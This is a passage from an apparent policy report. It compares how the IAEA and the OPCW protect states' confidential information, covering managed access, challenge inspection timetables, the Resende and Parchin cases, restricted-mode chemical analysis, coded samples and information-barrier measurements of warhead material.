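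The department trains staff in security and regularly tests whether the training works. After a rise in criminal and targeted intrusion attempts, it completed a major project to detect and respond to incidents on its internet-facing network. It was also replacing its entry-control system and parts of its alarms and video monitoring, and expected to finish in early 2026. The report's section on information security gives no figures for successful intrusions or for breaches by staff, so readers can't judge from it how well these defences have worked.

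States increasingly send their information through a secure website, the State Declarations Portal, which 127 states had joined by the end of June 2025. They can use it to submit nuclear material accounts, declarations under the Additional Protocol and facility design questionnaires. The portal has several layers of security and logs each exchange. Attackers can still try to break into it, which gives a state with valuable designs another reason to let inspectors view them only on its own premises.

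Need-to-know works less well for the analysts who assess a whole country. For each state, an evaluation group examines all the information relevant to safeguards, because the Agency looks for inconsistencies between declarations, inspection results, satellite images and trade data. Committees review the group's reports, and every year special teams recheck a selection of them. All these people have a good reason for their access, but a spy would gain much more from a member of an evaluation group than from an inspector who knew a single plant.

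Some information also leaves the Agency's premises in samples sent for analysis. The Agency's network of analytical laboratories includes 26 that belong to 13 member states and the European Commission, so the secrecy of some results depends on people the Agency does not employ.

Staff Regulation 1.06, as quoted in Iran's letter, forbids IAEA staff to pass unpublished information from their work to any person or government unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. They also may not use it for private advantage, or publish anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. These duties continue after they leave. Departing employees must affirm that they have no confidential safeguards documents and undertake never to disclose confidential information they learned at the Agency. This makes the obligation hard to forget, but it does not solve the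 problem Brazil raised in 1996, because a former inspector may live in a country whose courts have no interest in a breach.

### What the Board may see

The paragraph of INFCIRC/153 that contains the general ban on disclosure also contains the most important exception. As under the 1960s rules, the Agency may give the Board "specific information" about safeguards in a state, but only as far as the Agency's responsibilities require. The same limit applies to what staff may receive. The paragraph does not give the inspected state a veto over what the Board learns.

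The Agency could hardly work without this exception. The Board's 35 member states decide what to do when a state may have broken its agreement, and few of them would vote to condemn it without being told what was wrong. A report that accuses a state needs evidence, which comes from confidential inspections.

When nothing is wrong, the Board needs very little information. The Secretariat gives it an annual Safeguards Implementation Report with the Agency's conclusions and data on facilities, inspection effort and costs. Rosenthal and colleagues note that these reports describe the general results of additional protocols but not those for individual states. The cover of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". In June 2025 the Board took note of the report for 2024 and released only a statement of the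 conclusions, with some background and a summary.

Reports on a disputed case give the Board much more information. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the June report on Iran, went to the Board and in parallel to the UN Security Council. It quotes Iran's statement in February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It also describes the IAEA's request, four days later, to examine and verify design information at an enrichment plant, which had been due in June 2025. A reader can follow the dispute almost letter by letter, but the correspondence would help a rival engineer very little.

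The Board also influences how much information counts as necessary, because it requests many of these reports. It requested the June report in a resolution of November 2025. In a later resolution (IAEA, 2026), it asked the Director General to report on Iran again at the Board's next regular session. Board members that want information about a country can therefore make it necessary for the Secretariat to report on that country.

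Reports to the Board then reach states that are not on it, because the Secretariat distributes them through GovAtom, a website for member governments. In its 2021 letter, Iran claimed that GovAtom had more than 1,000 users, from all the member states, and that some still had access after leaving their countries' missions in Vienna. The wide distribution explains how the press can obtain a report soon after the Board receives it. INFCIRC/153 provides for reports to the Board but doesn't mention sending them to other member states. Those states can reply that they also rely on safeguards and may soon be elected to the Board, but that is more a reason to change the agreement's wording than an interpretation of it.

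In the 1960s, the Board could decide by itself to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. INFCIRC/153 allows the Agency to publish summarised information on nuclear material only if the Board approves and the states directly concerned agree. Iran argues that this rule requires its consent before the Board publishes any report about Iran, but the Board has released such reports on its own authority.

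### The two rulebooks compared

The IAEA and the OPCW share some basic rules. For example, both limit access to confidential information to staff who need it for their work, and both require staff to keep it secret even after they leave. The two agencies differ on several points that matter to an inspected state.

| Point | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Published policy | Unpublished Board papers |
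| Classification levels | Three, with published criteria and examples | More than one, with unpublished criteria |
| State's control over classification | Sets and changes the level of its own information | May request classification and can veto declassification |
| Other states' access to declarations | All members can receive them | The Board receives specific information as far as necessary |
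| Access for Secretariat staff | State receives at least 30 days' notice | State can reject inspectors, with no published duty to give notice about other staff |
| Promise on leaving | Signed secrecy agreement lasts five more years | Undertaking has no time limit |
| Disputes over confidentiality | A special commission | No standing body |

An engineer at a chemical firm can look up how the OPCW will treat a process flow diagram and who must approve a copy, while an engineer at a nuclear plant has to ask the government. It is hard to see what the IAEA gains by not publishing its rules, since the OPCW has published its criteria without revealing anyone's secrets. The lack of published rules also makes disputes harder to judge, because when a state complains that the Agency has ignored its request for classification, outsiders can't check whether the Agency was obliged to grant it.

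The IAEA gives states more power over inspectors than over analysts. Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there, and the state can object at any time afterwards. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The Additional Protocol makes assignment quicker by treating a state as having accepted an inspector if it does not reject them within three months. Neither text requires the Agency to tell a state before a new analyst in Vienna reads its file, but the OPCW must give that notice. For a state worried about people who can see its whole programme, notice about analysts matters more than control over inspectors.

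The OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission, separate from its Secretariat, that can settle disputes about confidentiality. States have proposed something similar for the IAEA at least twice. In October 1996 South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to monitor the new regime and check that inspectors followed the rules, but the negotiators did not adopt it. Iran asked for a commission in its 2021 letter and cited the OPCW as a model. As the Secretariat told the negotiators in 1996, INFCIRC/153 provides for a state to settle a claim against the Agency under international law, but that is a slow and uncertain way to find out who leaked a report. In practice, a state that suspects a leak has to complain to the Secretariat or the Board, even though the Secretariat's staff or the Board's members, who received the report, may have leaked it.

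## Limiting what inspectors see on site

A state does not have to rely on classification, need-to-know rules or secrecy agreements to protect information that inspectors never see. Section C of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets member states take the measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as they still demonstrate compliance. When inspectors arrive, the state may tell them which equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.

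At the English pesticide factory, a facility agreement could settle most of these questions in advance. Managed access matters more in a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere in the accused state, including at sites it has never declared.

### The timetable of a challenge inspection

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, sets out the procedure for challenge inspections in Part X. The accusing state sends the Director-General and the Executive Council a request that describes the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, according to Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), which reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked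 through an imaginary case.

The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry, usually an airport. The other deadlines run from their arrival there. At an undeclared site they are:

| Hours after arrival | What the inspected state must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
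| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Given them access inside the requested perimeter |

The last deadline is so late because the two sides may spend up to 72 hours at the site negotiating the perimeter. If they can't agree, the perimeter the state proposed becomes final. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state consents. Declared sites have shorter deadlines. At a chemical plant, for example, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and go in after a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours.

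A state with an undeclared site can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. That is ample time to put away sensitive papers, and it may also be enough to remove evidence. While they wait, inspectors may take air, soil and effluent samples in a band 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also inspect vehicles leaving the site, although the state can limit what they see in those too.

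OPCW inspectors may not search people or private passenger cars. Tucker describes a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant during which dozens of vehicles left at once at a change of shift. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums, and nothing would have stopped an employee from driving away with incriminating papers. This gap is tolerable in a treaty about chemicals, because militarily useful quantities are bulky. It would be much more serious if the evidence were a disk holding model weights.

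### Negotiating over each room

Once inside, inspectors must negotiate with the state over which places they may enter, what they may do there and what information the state will provide. Under the Verification Annex, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and constitutional protection of property. It may also take measures needed to protect national security, but it may not use either exception to hide a violation.

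The annex lists some measures that a state can take and allows others. Staff can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers, and switch off instruments that show data. These measures hide secrets while still letting inspectors into the room. For example, a cloth over a control panel hides a reactor's temperature but leaves the reactor visible. The state may also restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals.

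Under random selective access, inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings or rooms to enter. In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In Tucker's example, the team waits at the door of a pilot plant while one member walks through to check for prohibited weapons or activities. Only that member learns the plant's layout, but the others have to accept that person's account of what was inside.

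A state that gives less than full access must also make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way and to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let the inspectors look into a closed space from its entrance. If they suspect a covered object is a vessel for making nerve agent, seeing that its lower half consists of electronics may satisfy them without revealing what the electronics do.

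The annex does not say who settles disagreements about access. The workshop's participants thought that a state could use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agreed to it. But the annex also gives the state a "right to take measures" to protect sensitive installations, and the state controls entry to the site. The inspectors' main leverage is their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this let them do their job. Delay also helps the state, because the 84 hours include nights and any time spent arguing over one laboratory leaves less for the others.

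The state can also ask for changes to the report. It receives a draft within 20 days of the inspection and may identify confidential data, unrelated to chemical weapons, that it does not want circulated outside the Secretariat. The Secretariat should adopt the state's proposed changes "wherever possible", but makes the final decision. Details that bear on the accusation go into an appendix that stays in the Secretariat.

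The accusing state's observer is harder to control. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer may enter, but the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings throughout. The observer may also contact the accusing state's embassy at any time, using equipment that the inspected state has to provide. Keeping the observer out of a room is therefore only a partial defence, and a state that wants to keep something from its accuser has to hide it from the inspectors too.

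### Trial inspections

States argued for several years before they accepted these rules. According to Greco, the negotiators' 1989 consultations produced a paper that supported inspections "anywhere, at any time and without delay", with no right of refusal. The paper left open who would decide if the inspectors and the state disagreed. Some states, particularly non-aligned ones, were reluctant to accept mandatory inspections because they feared losing confidential information. The US administration also began to favour a limited right to refuse.

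Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States later proposed that the perimeter should require the inspected state's approval. Critics attacked this more than any other part of their proposal. Under the final treaty, a state can insist on its own perimeter but gains little except time, because its perimeter must contain the whole requested perimeter and the state must still give access inside the requested one.

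Governments inspected their own sites to test what they might be agreeing to. A British defence minister said that Britain was the first country to do practical work on challenge inspections, and had completed six practice inspections at government sites in two years (Hansard, 1990). The aim was to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security, particularly at sensitive sites.

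Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation at the negotiations, recalls in *Inspections on Request* that the early British trials went badly. The hosts granted access little by little, and sometimes the inspectors argued at length to enter a building and found it empty. This made the inspectors more suspicious, and they demanded more access. The British devised random selective access to avoid such arguments.

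They used it at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose and enter 20% of the visible bunkers in a highly secured area. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited outside while staff masked the sensitive features, and someone checked that the staff carried nothing away. The inspectors never learned how much the whole area held. They also had no portable equipment for testing a weapon's contents. Cooper thought such equipment, which became available later, would have made it simple to show that the weapons were not chemical.

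The second site designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, some of which did not match actual rooms, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to inspect. The hosts covered objects in each zone only if they considered them too small to hold anything relevant to the Convention. They divided the most secret zones into sub-zones and let the inspectors choose again. According to Cooper, the inspectors, including a nuclear scientist, could not work out the building's purpose or the types and quantities of material in it.

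Cooper argued that because the hosts could not have predicted which zones would be chosen, none of the zones could contain chemical weapons. That conclusion is too strong, because inspectors who choose eight zones out of forty at random have only a 20% chance of finding a weapon hidden in one of them. If five zones contain weapons, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 69%. Random selection is therefore much better at ruling out a large stockpile spread across a site than a single small laboratory. A one-in-five risk of exposure may still deter some governments from hiding weapons, but that is weaker evidence that a site has none than inspecting the other thirty-two zones would be.

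Participants in Tucker's workshop raised a related objection. In the workshop's imaginary case, inspectors agreed to enter five randomly selected rooms out of a research laboratory's fifteen. Some participants thought random selection was inappropriate there, because it works best for rooms that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers, and a laboratory's rooms differ. Several wanted the inspectors to walk past all the open doors before choosing five rooms to examine closely. The inspectors would then have learned something about every room, which a state with a secret in one of them would want to prevent.

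West Germany tried a different approach in August 1989, at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes how five inspectors looked mainly for indirect signs of chemical weapons. After a briefing, they toured the depot by bus and noted the staff's clothing, the treatment of liquid waste, and whether plants were growing poorly. They then randomly checked places such as the medical station, the workshops and the scrapyard. A depot that stores nerve agent needs decontamination equipment and extra safety precautions for its staff, and it is difficult to hide all of these from inspectors who know what to look for.

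The depot's staff withheld some information and access. The escorts refused to answer questions about manpower and guards, which they considered irrelevant. The inspectors looked inside only two ammunition stores and left sealed containers closed. They still finished in about six hours, once it was clear that they would learn nothing more significant. West Germany concluded that inspectors could dispel a suspicion of chemical weapons "with a fairly high degree of certainty" without learning sensitive information. It added that, in doubtful cases, they should be able to enter sensitive areas after the staff had covered papers, switched off computers and protected classified components. The Verification Annex contains very similar measures.

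Other countries chose easier or more commercial sites. According to the news chronology published with Cooper's article, France held its first trial at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", and Canada inspected a pharmaceutical site partly to study the effect on confidential business information. Greco reports that the United States tested an East German proposal that inspectors begin with the least intrusive steps and go further only if the results required it.

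The British and German trials are good evidence that an honest state can show it is complying without revealing much else. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a dishonest state, because their accounts do not describe any mock chemical weapons hidden for the inspectors to find. The inspectors and hosts in each trial also worked for the same government, so neither had to worry that a hostile state would learn what the hosts had failed to cover.

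By 2002, several more countries had held trials, some with OPCW staff, and opinion on managed access was mixed. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that a state can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. But the workshop's report objected to treating managed access as a panacea, since only the inspected state asks for it and it offers inspectors few benefits, if any. The report also found that some of the worst briefings had come from staff at US military sites, who tended to tell inspectors as little as possible. Logging off computers protected information particularly well, because the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts, who might have known what to ask for.

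### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

States added managed access to the IAEA's rules a few years after they put it in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol applies it to the wider access that the protocol created, for example to a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. The Agency must work out arrangements with any state that asks for managed access.

The article lets a state use managed access only to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to comply with rules on safety and on guarding nuclear material and sites, or to keep business secrets. Unlike the Verification Annex, it does not mention national security, so a state with an ordinary military secret in a building on a nuclear site would have to justify protecting it on one of those grounds. The United States, which has nuclear weapons to protect, added a national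 security exclusion to its own protocol.

Under Article 7, the arrangements also may not stop the Agency from doing what it must to give "credible assurance" that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. Unlike the OPCW's annex, which lists covers and logged-off computers, Article 7 lists no measures. It sets what the inspection must achieve and leaves the method to negotiation. At a centrifuge workshop, the state might cover the machine that shapes the rotors and let inspectors wipe the surfaces around it. The wipes could reveal traces of uranium, which should not be there, without showing how the machine works.

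When it submits its declaration, a state may name the places where it expects to use managed access. It would be wise to do so, because the IAEA may give only two hours' notice before visiting a nuclear site. The state also needs to have covers for sensitive items ready in advance, whereas a state facing an OPCW challenge inspection has days to find them.

Rosenthal and colleagues trace the protocol to 1991, when discoveries in Iraq led to a review of the whole safeguards system. The negotiators in Committee 24 started from a draft the Secretariat submitted in May 1996. Besides managed access, they had to deal with constitutional and legal limits on what a state could make its citizens do. A government that wants to cover a machine needs a different rule from one that cannot legally force a private firm to admit inspectors. Article 5 therefore provides that a state unable to give access to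 certain locations outside nuclear sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means without delay. It offers no such alternative for buildings on a nuclear site.

### Short visits to centrifuge halls

Owners of centrifuge technology had reached a compromise over inspectors' access long before Article 7. A centrifuge enrichment plant spins uranium gas in thousands of machines, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs if the operator changes the piping or feeds already enriched uranium back through the machines. Inspectors who only measured the declared uranium entering and leaving the plant might miss such misuse. But an expert who could study the cascade hall at length might learn how the centrifuges work.

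From 1980 to 1983, Australia, Japan, the United States and the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany) worked on the problem with the IAEA and the European inspectorate, Euratom. Their Hexapartite Safeguards Project adopted "limited-frequency unannounced access" after considering whether to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls altogether and rely on checks around them. Inspectors may ask to enter a hall without warning, and the operator has to admit them within two hours. For plants up to a certain size, they make four to twelve such visits a year.

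The two hours give an operator time to cover a sensitive component or remove a document, but should not be enough to reverse changes that would let a cascade make highly enriched uranium. Inside the hall, the inspectors follow an agreed route. The rotors and bearings stay hidden in their casings. The inspectors compare the pipes and valves with the design they have already checked, and look for equipment that could secretly add or remove uranium. They may also measure radiation or take samples.

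The compromise protects the design of the centrifuge well because the most valuable secrets are inside the casings, while much of the evidence of misuse is in the pipes outside them. It protects the arrangement of the hall less well, since inspectors have to know how the machines connect. The visits also reveal nothing about a secret plant somewhere else.

### The screens at Resende

In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much of an enrichment plant a state could hide from inspectors. Brazil was preparing to open a commercial plant at Resende, using centrifuges that its navy had developed. It had put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Brazil said its reason was commercial, because it considered its centrifuges more efficient than foreign ones and feared that inspectors would reveal how they worked. Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol,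 so the dispute concerned its ordinary safeguards agreement, under which a joint Brazilian–Argentine agency also inspects the plant.

The Agency objected that it could not check the plant properly if the panels hid too much. Some critics suspected that Brazil wanted to conceal the foreign origin of part of its design. American officials and arms control experts worried that Iran could demand any concession Brazil received, at a time when the Agency was asking Iran for more access.

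Inspectors visited in October 2004, and the two sides announced an agreement the following month. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. The Agency accepted that this access, combined with measurements of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, allowed it to verify that Brazil was not diverting material. The plant began operating in 2006.

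Brazil hid more than the Urenco countries did, because its panels covered even the centrifuge casings. Inspectors had less visual evidence of what each machine was or whether Brazil had replaced it with a better one, so they had to rely more on measurements and the visible piping. This is reasonable when inspectors want to know where the uranium goes. It would not have worked if the agreement had limited each centrifuge's performance, because inspectors would have had to check the machines that the panels hid.

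### Sampling at Parchin

The dispute over Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran, involved much deeper mistrust than the one over Resende, a declared plant in a country that few governments suspected of building a bomb. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a steel chamber in a building at Parchin in about 2000, to test explosives that could be used in a nuclear weapon. Iran denied this. Inspectors had visited other parts of Parchin twice in 2005. When the IAEA asked in early 2012 to see the suspect building, Iran refused, arguing that Parchin was a conventional military site that the IAEA had already inspected.

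Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing and altering structures around the building and moving large amounts of soil. Access became possible only in 2015, alongside the nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. Iran and the IAEA made a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin. That August, the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the arrangement, under which Iranians rather than inspectors would take the samples.

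This caused an outcry, particularly among Republicans in the US Congress, who said that the suspect was collecting the evidence. The Agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, replied that the arrangement was technically sound and consistent with established practice. That September, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces inside the building to collect samples, without inspectors beside them, while the Agency monitored the process. Amano said that the Agency could confirm where the samples came from and that nobody had tampered with them. He and the head of the safeguards department also entered the building briefly and found that it had recently been renovated and contained no equipment.

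In its final assessment that December, the Agency reported that the samples contained two particles of apparently processed natural uranium. It considered this too little to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also rejected Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives, because neither the samples nor the satellite images supported it. The Agency judged that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously damaged inspectors' ability to verify what had happened there. The Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work two weeks later.

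The three-year delay probably did more harm than letting Iranians take the samples, which critics concentrated on. No sampling method could recover evidence that Iran might already have carted away, and a state that needs only to cover something secret does not need to remove the soil. At chemical plants, the operator's staff also draw the samples. This can be safe if the inspectors choose the places, watch closely and control the samples afterwards, but outsiders could not check how well the IAEA had done so in Iran because the arrangement was secret.

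Iran kept the rest of the complex out of sight. Under those terms, the inspectors got enough evidence to doubt Iran's account of one building, but not enough to support a different account. An honest state with a sensitive military site could have made the same objections to access in 2012 as a guilty one, and the Agency had no way to compel access.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The chemical treaty's drafters intended the challenge inspection for such cases, with deadlines of hours rather than years. No state appears to have requested one. Tucker recorded no request in the Convention's first five years, and none had come to light by late 2026. A secret request is unlikely because it would have to go to the 41-member Executive Council. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that the Secretariat was still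 reporting to the Council on its preparations in July 2025, as the Convention's first review conference had asked.

By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at the US base at Guantanamo Bay. Tucker suggests that an accuser might hesitate to request an inspection because doing so could expose its intelligence sources, and the accused state might retaliate with a request of its own. The longer states wait, the more dramatic the first request becomes, and observers may expect it to uncover clear proof of a violation.

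The experts at the workshop thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing access would do it less political damage than being caught. Managed access could make such a refusal look legitimate, because a guilty state can claim that the building holds a military secret and offer the inspectors documents about it instead, as the rules allow an honest state to do. Friendly trials could not show whether inspectors could tell a guilty state from an honest one, or whether the Council would act on a report whose only finding was inadequate access.

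Practical problems are also untested. The trials before 2002 used teams of about ten people, while the workshop's scenario needed 30 for a single industrial complex of about 700 acres. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard, which would make it hard to judge whether an excuse for a locked door is plausible.

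Money may be a more immediate obstacle. In the workshop's scenario, the OPCW spent so much of its limited funds on the inspection that it had to cut its routine visits to industry. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

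## Instruments that give inspectors only an answer

Covers and locked doors can't protect a secret that is inside the thing inspectors have to measure, such as a chemical mixture or a nuclear warhead. For these cases, engineers have built instruments that collect detailed data but show inspectors only an agreed answer, for example that a sample contains a nerve agent. Arms control specialists call such an instrument an information barrier.

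### Chemical analysis in restricted mode

The OPCW's main instrument for analysing samples is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. Inspectors prepare the sample and inject about a millionth of a litre of it into the chromatograph, which vaporises it and drives the vapour through a long, thin column. Different chemicals take different times to come out. The spectrometer breaks up each one as it emerges and records the masses of the fragments. Inspectors can identify the chemical from the resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum.

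Without restrictions, this reveals a great deal. *AMDIS*, by Mallard, Stein and Toropov, describes an analysis of cardamom oil in which their software picked out 341 separate components, including traces of pesticides and caffeine, where typical software might have found 50. A similar list for the imaginary pesticide factory's reaction mixture would be very useful to a competitor.

The treaty's preparatory commission therefore required equipment that would record chemicals relevant to the inspection and suppress everything else. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* describes early work on this at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The OPCW adopted AMDIS, a program that Steve Stein began writing in 1995 at NIST, the US government's measurement institute. At the time, an analyst could find a chemical agent only by studying the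 data file in detail, and would see the other ingredients too. AMDIS searches the file automatically, comparing each component with a library of chemical agents and their precursors, and reports only the matches.

In restricted mode, the program takes in the full data on the sample but displays only the names of any matching chemicals and some information about the quality of each match. In an example from Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, two closely related nerve agents each match their library entries with a score of 97 out of 100. The library is drawn from the OPCW Central Analytical Database, whose contents member states approve. The factory's catalyst is not in the library, so the screen shows nothing about it.

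The instrument still records the raw data, but on a removable hard disk that the inspected state can keep. The OPCW also lets the state ask for extra cleaning of the equipment, in case traces of the sample remain inside. If nothing else will protect the secret, the whole instrument can stay at the plant.

Parshall and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of scientific developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called this way of working "very nonintrusive", but it can cause inspectors to miss things. The Convention's schedules define whole families of chemicals, and the main nerve agent families have more than 270,000 possible members. In 2014 the database covered about 5,000 chemicals, which would be less than 2% of those members even if all 5,000 were nerve agents. States have stockpiled only a few of these agents, so inspectors using the database should catch a government that revives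 an old weapons programme, but they might miss one that makes a new variant.

Some poisons were not on the schedules. Parshall and colleagues gave the Novichok nerve agents as an example in 2002, and states added them only after somebody used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. A chemist looking at the full data might notice an unfamiliar phosphorus compound and ask about it, but would have no reason to ask if shown only an empty list of matches.

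Ricin and saxitoxin, two Schedule 1 poisons, can't go through a gas chromatograph. Forman and Gregg describe disposable kits for these poisons, which resemble pregnancy tests and take about 20 minutes. Each kit reacts to only one substance, so it needs no software to hide the other ingredients.

The program can also report a banned chemical that is not there. Mallard (2008), in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, looked for harmless chemicals whose spectra resemble those of scheduled ones. Most of the false matches with Schedule 1 chemicals involved the family that includes sarin, and all of these disappeared when Mallard also compared how long each chemical took to pass through the column. For the family that includes the nerve agent VX, Mallard had too little timing data to rule out every false match.

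To clear itself after a false match, an honest firm may have to show inspectors the full spectrum, which is the data it wanted to hide. The OPCW acknowledges that restricted mode can stop its chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample.

Restricted mode also rules out quicker equipment. According to Forman and Gregg, the OPCW's hand-held infrared and laser instruments, and a smaller portable chromatograph, were not set up for restricted mode. The instrument that was set up for it is bulky and slow to install. Inspectors have only 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant or a producer of discrete organic chemicals, and Parshall and colleagues considered that too short for an analysis with the methods of 2002.

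### Samples without names

If on-site analysis leaves a question open, the OPCW can send part of the sample to at least two outside laboratories. The laboratories can use every technique they have, so the restricted software no longer protects the firm. The OPCW relies instead on secrecy agreements and on telling the laboratories as little as possible. It does not publicly disclose which laboratories contribute to a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories* page.

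The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a full trial of the procedure. A laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid, which an OPCW official divided, sealed and sent to the OPCW's laboratory at Rijswijk, near The Hague. Staff there made two more liquids that looked the same as the sample, one with a known scheduled chemical in it and one without any. They then sent identical sets of three vials, one of the real sample and one of each added liquid, to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States.

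The analysts could not tell from the vials which one held the real sample. This protected the source of the sample. It also tested the laboratories, because a laboratory that missed the known chemical or found something in the blank would have discredited its own results. All three laboratories passed. They also found the same scheduled chemical in the real sample, and one reported a second after concentrating the liquid considerably.

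Transport and storage went less smoothly. Bad weather held up one container overnight, and missing paperwork delayed another for three days. The exercise also exposed weaknesses in physical security at Rijswijk. The OPCW concluded that it would need guards there around the clock whenever it held real samples.

Some governments don't accept even coded samples as safe. The US Senate approved the Convention on the condition that no sample taken in the United States may leave the country for analysis.

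The IAEA uses coded samples far more often. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. The cloths go to the Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. According to the IAEA, staff there remove the name of the country and the place of collection. They screen the samples and send many to laboratories in member states, along with disguised control samples. In 2021 the IAEA collected more than 470 environmental samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of them.

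Coding a sample protects the identity of the inspected state better than it protects the facts about its material, because the outside laboratory must see the result in order to report it. If a cloth carried uranium with an unusual composition, an expert might still guess which plant it came from.

### Signed pictures and shared detectors

The IAEA leaves cameras and sensors in nuclear plants for months, often in rooms that only the operator's staff enter. Its modern cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering. The cameras add a digital signature to each picture, a code calculated from the picture and a secret key. If anyone changes the picture later, the code no longer matches it. The cameras also encrypt the pictures so that an outsider who intercepts them can't view them.

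Inspectors in Vienna can see a camera's pictures even when they are signed and encrypted. Signatures protect the Agency from a dishonest operator, and encryption protects the operator only from third parties. An operator who worries about what the inspectors will see has to negotiate where the camera points or propose a simpler sensor. For instance, a neutron counter beside a doorway can record that radioactive material passed at a certain time without showing the room, and a seal on a container reveals even less.

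Operators and inspectors sometimes need the same measurement, such as the weight of a uranium cylinder. Sharing one instrument saves money and space, but the inspectors then depend on equipment that the operator runs. The usual remedy is to give the IAEA its own copy of the signal, taken as close to the sensor as possible, before it reaches the operator's computer. The European Commission and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a device that copies data from the operator's instrument, signs them and passes them to the inspectors. They tried it at the Springfields fuel plant in England. The operator can't alter the copy unnoticed but could still tamper with the sensor, so the inspectors must also protect it or test it regularly.

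### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began working out how the Agency could check plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Some of this material was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape and mass were secret. The exact composition of Russian weapons plutonium was also secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and many IAEA inspectors come from those other states. Letting them take ordinary measurements could therefore have broken the treaty.

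The three parties agreed to check "attributes", a few facts about an object that each have a yes-or-no answer. For plutonium, the instrument would check that plutonium was present, that it was weapons grade, and that its amount exceeded an agreed minimum. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly the isotope plutonium-239, and the test was whether there was less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239.

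One detector inside the equipment measures gamma rays, whose energies reveal the proportions of the plutonium isotopes. Another counts neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240. A computer uses both measurements to calculate the mass of plutonium. For example, if the neutrons indicate 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6% of the plutonium, the object contains 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium. The computer compares this mass with the minimum and turns on a green or red light. The inspector sees the light but none of these figures.

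The designs also had an open mode, in which inspectors could put a plutonium sample with known, unclassified properties into the equipment, look at all the data, and check that the right light came on. In secure mode the screens stayed off, and opening the cabinet cut the power.

Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, demonstrated a related system to Russian experts in August 2000 and used it on a real weapon component. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov built its own version and demonstrated it to an American delegation in 2009 using plutonium reference samples. These demonstrations are good evidence that the measurement works. But the initiative had ended in 2002 with prototypes and a model legal agreement, and neither country submitted weapon parts to the Agency under it.

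### The UK–Norway work

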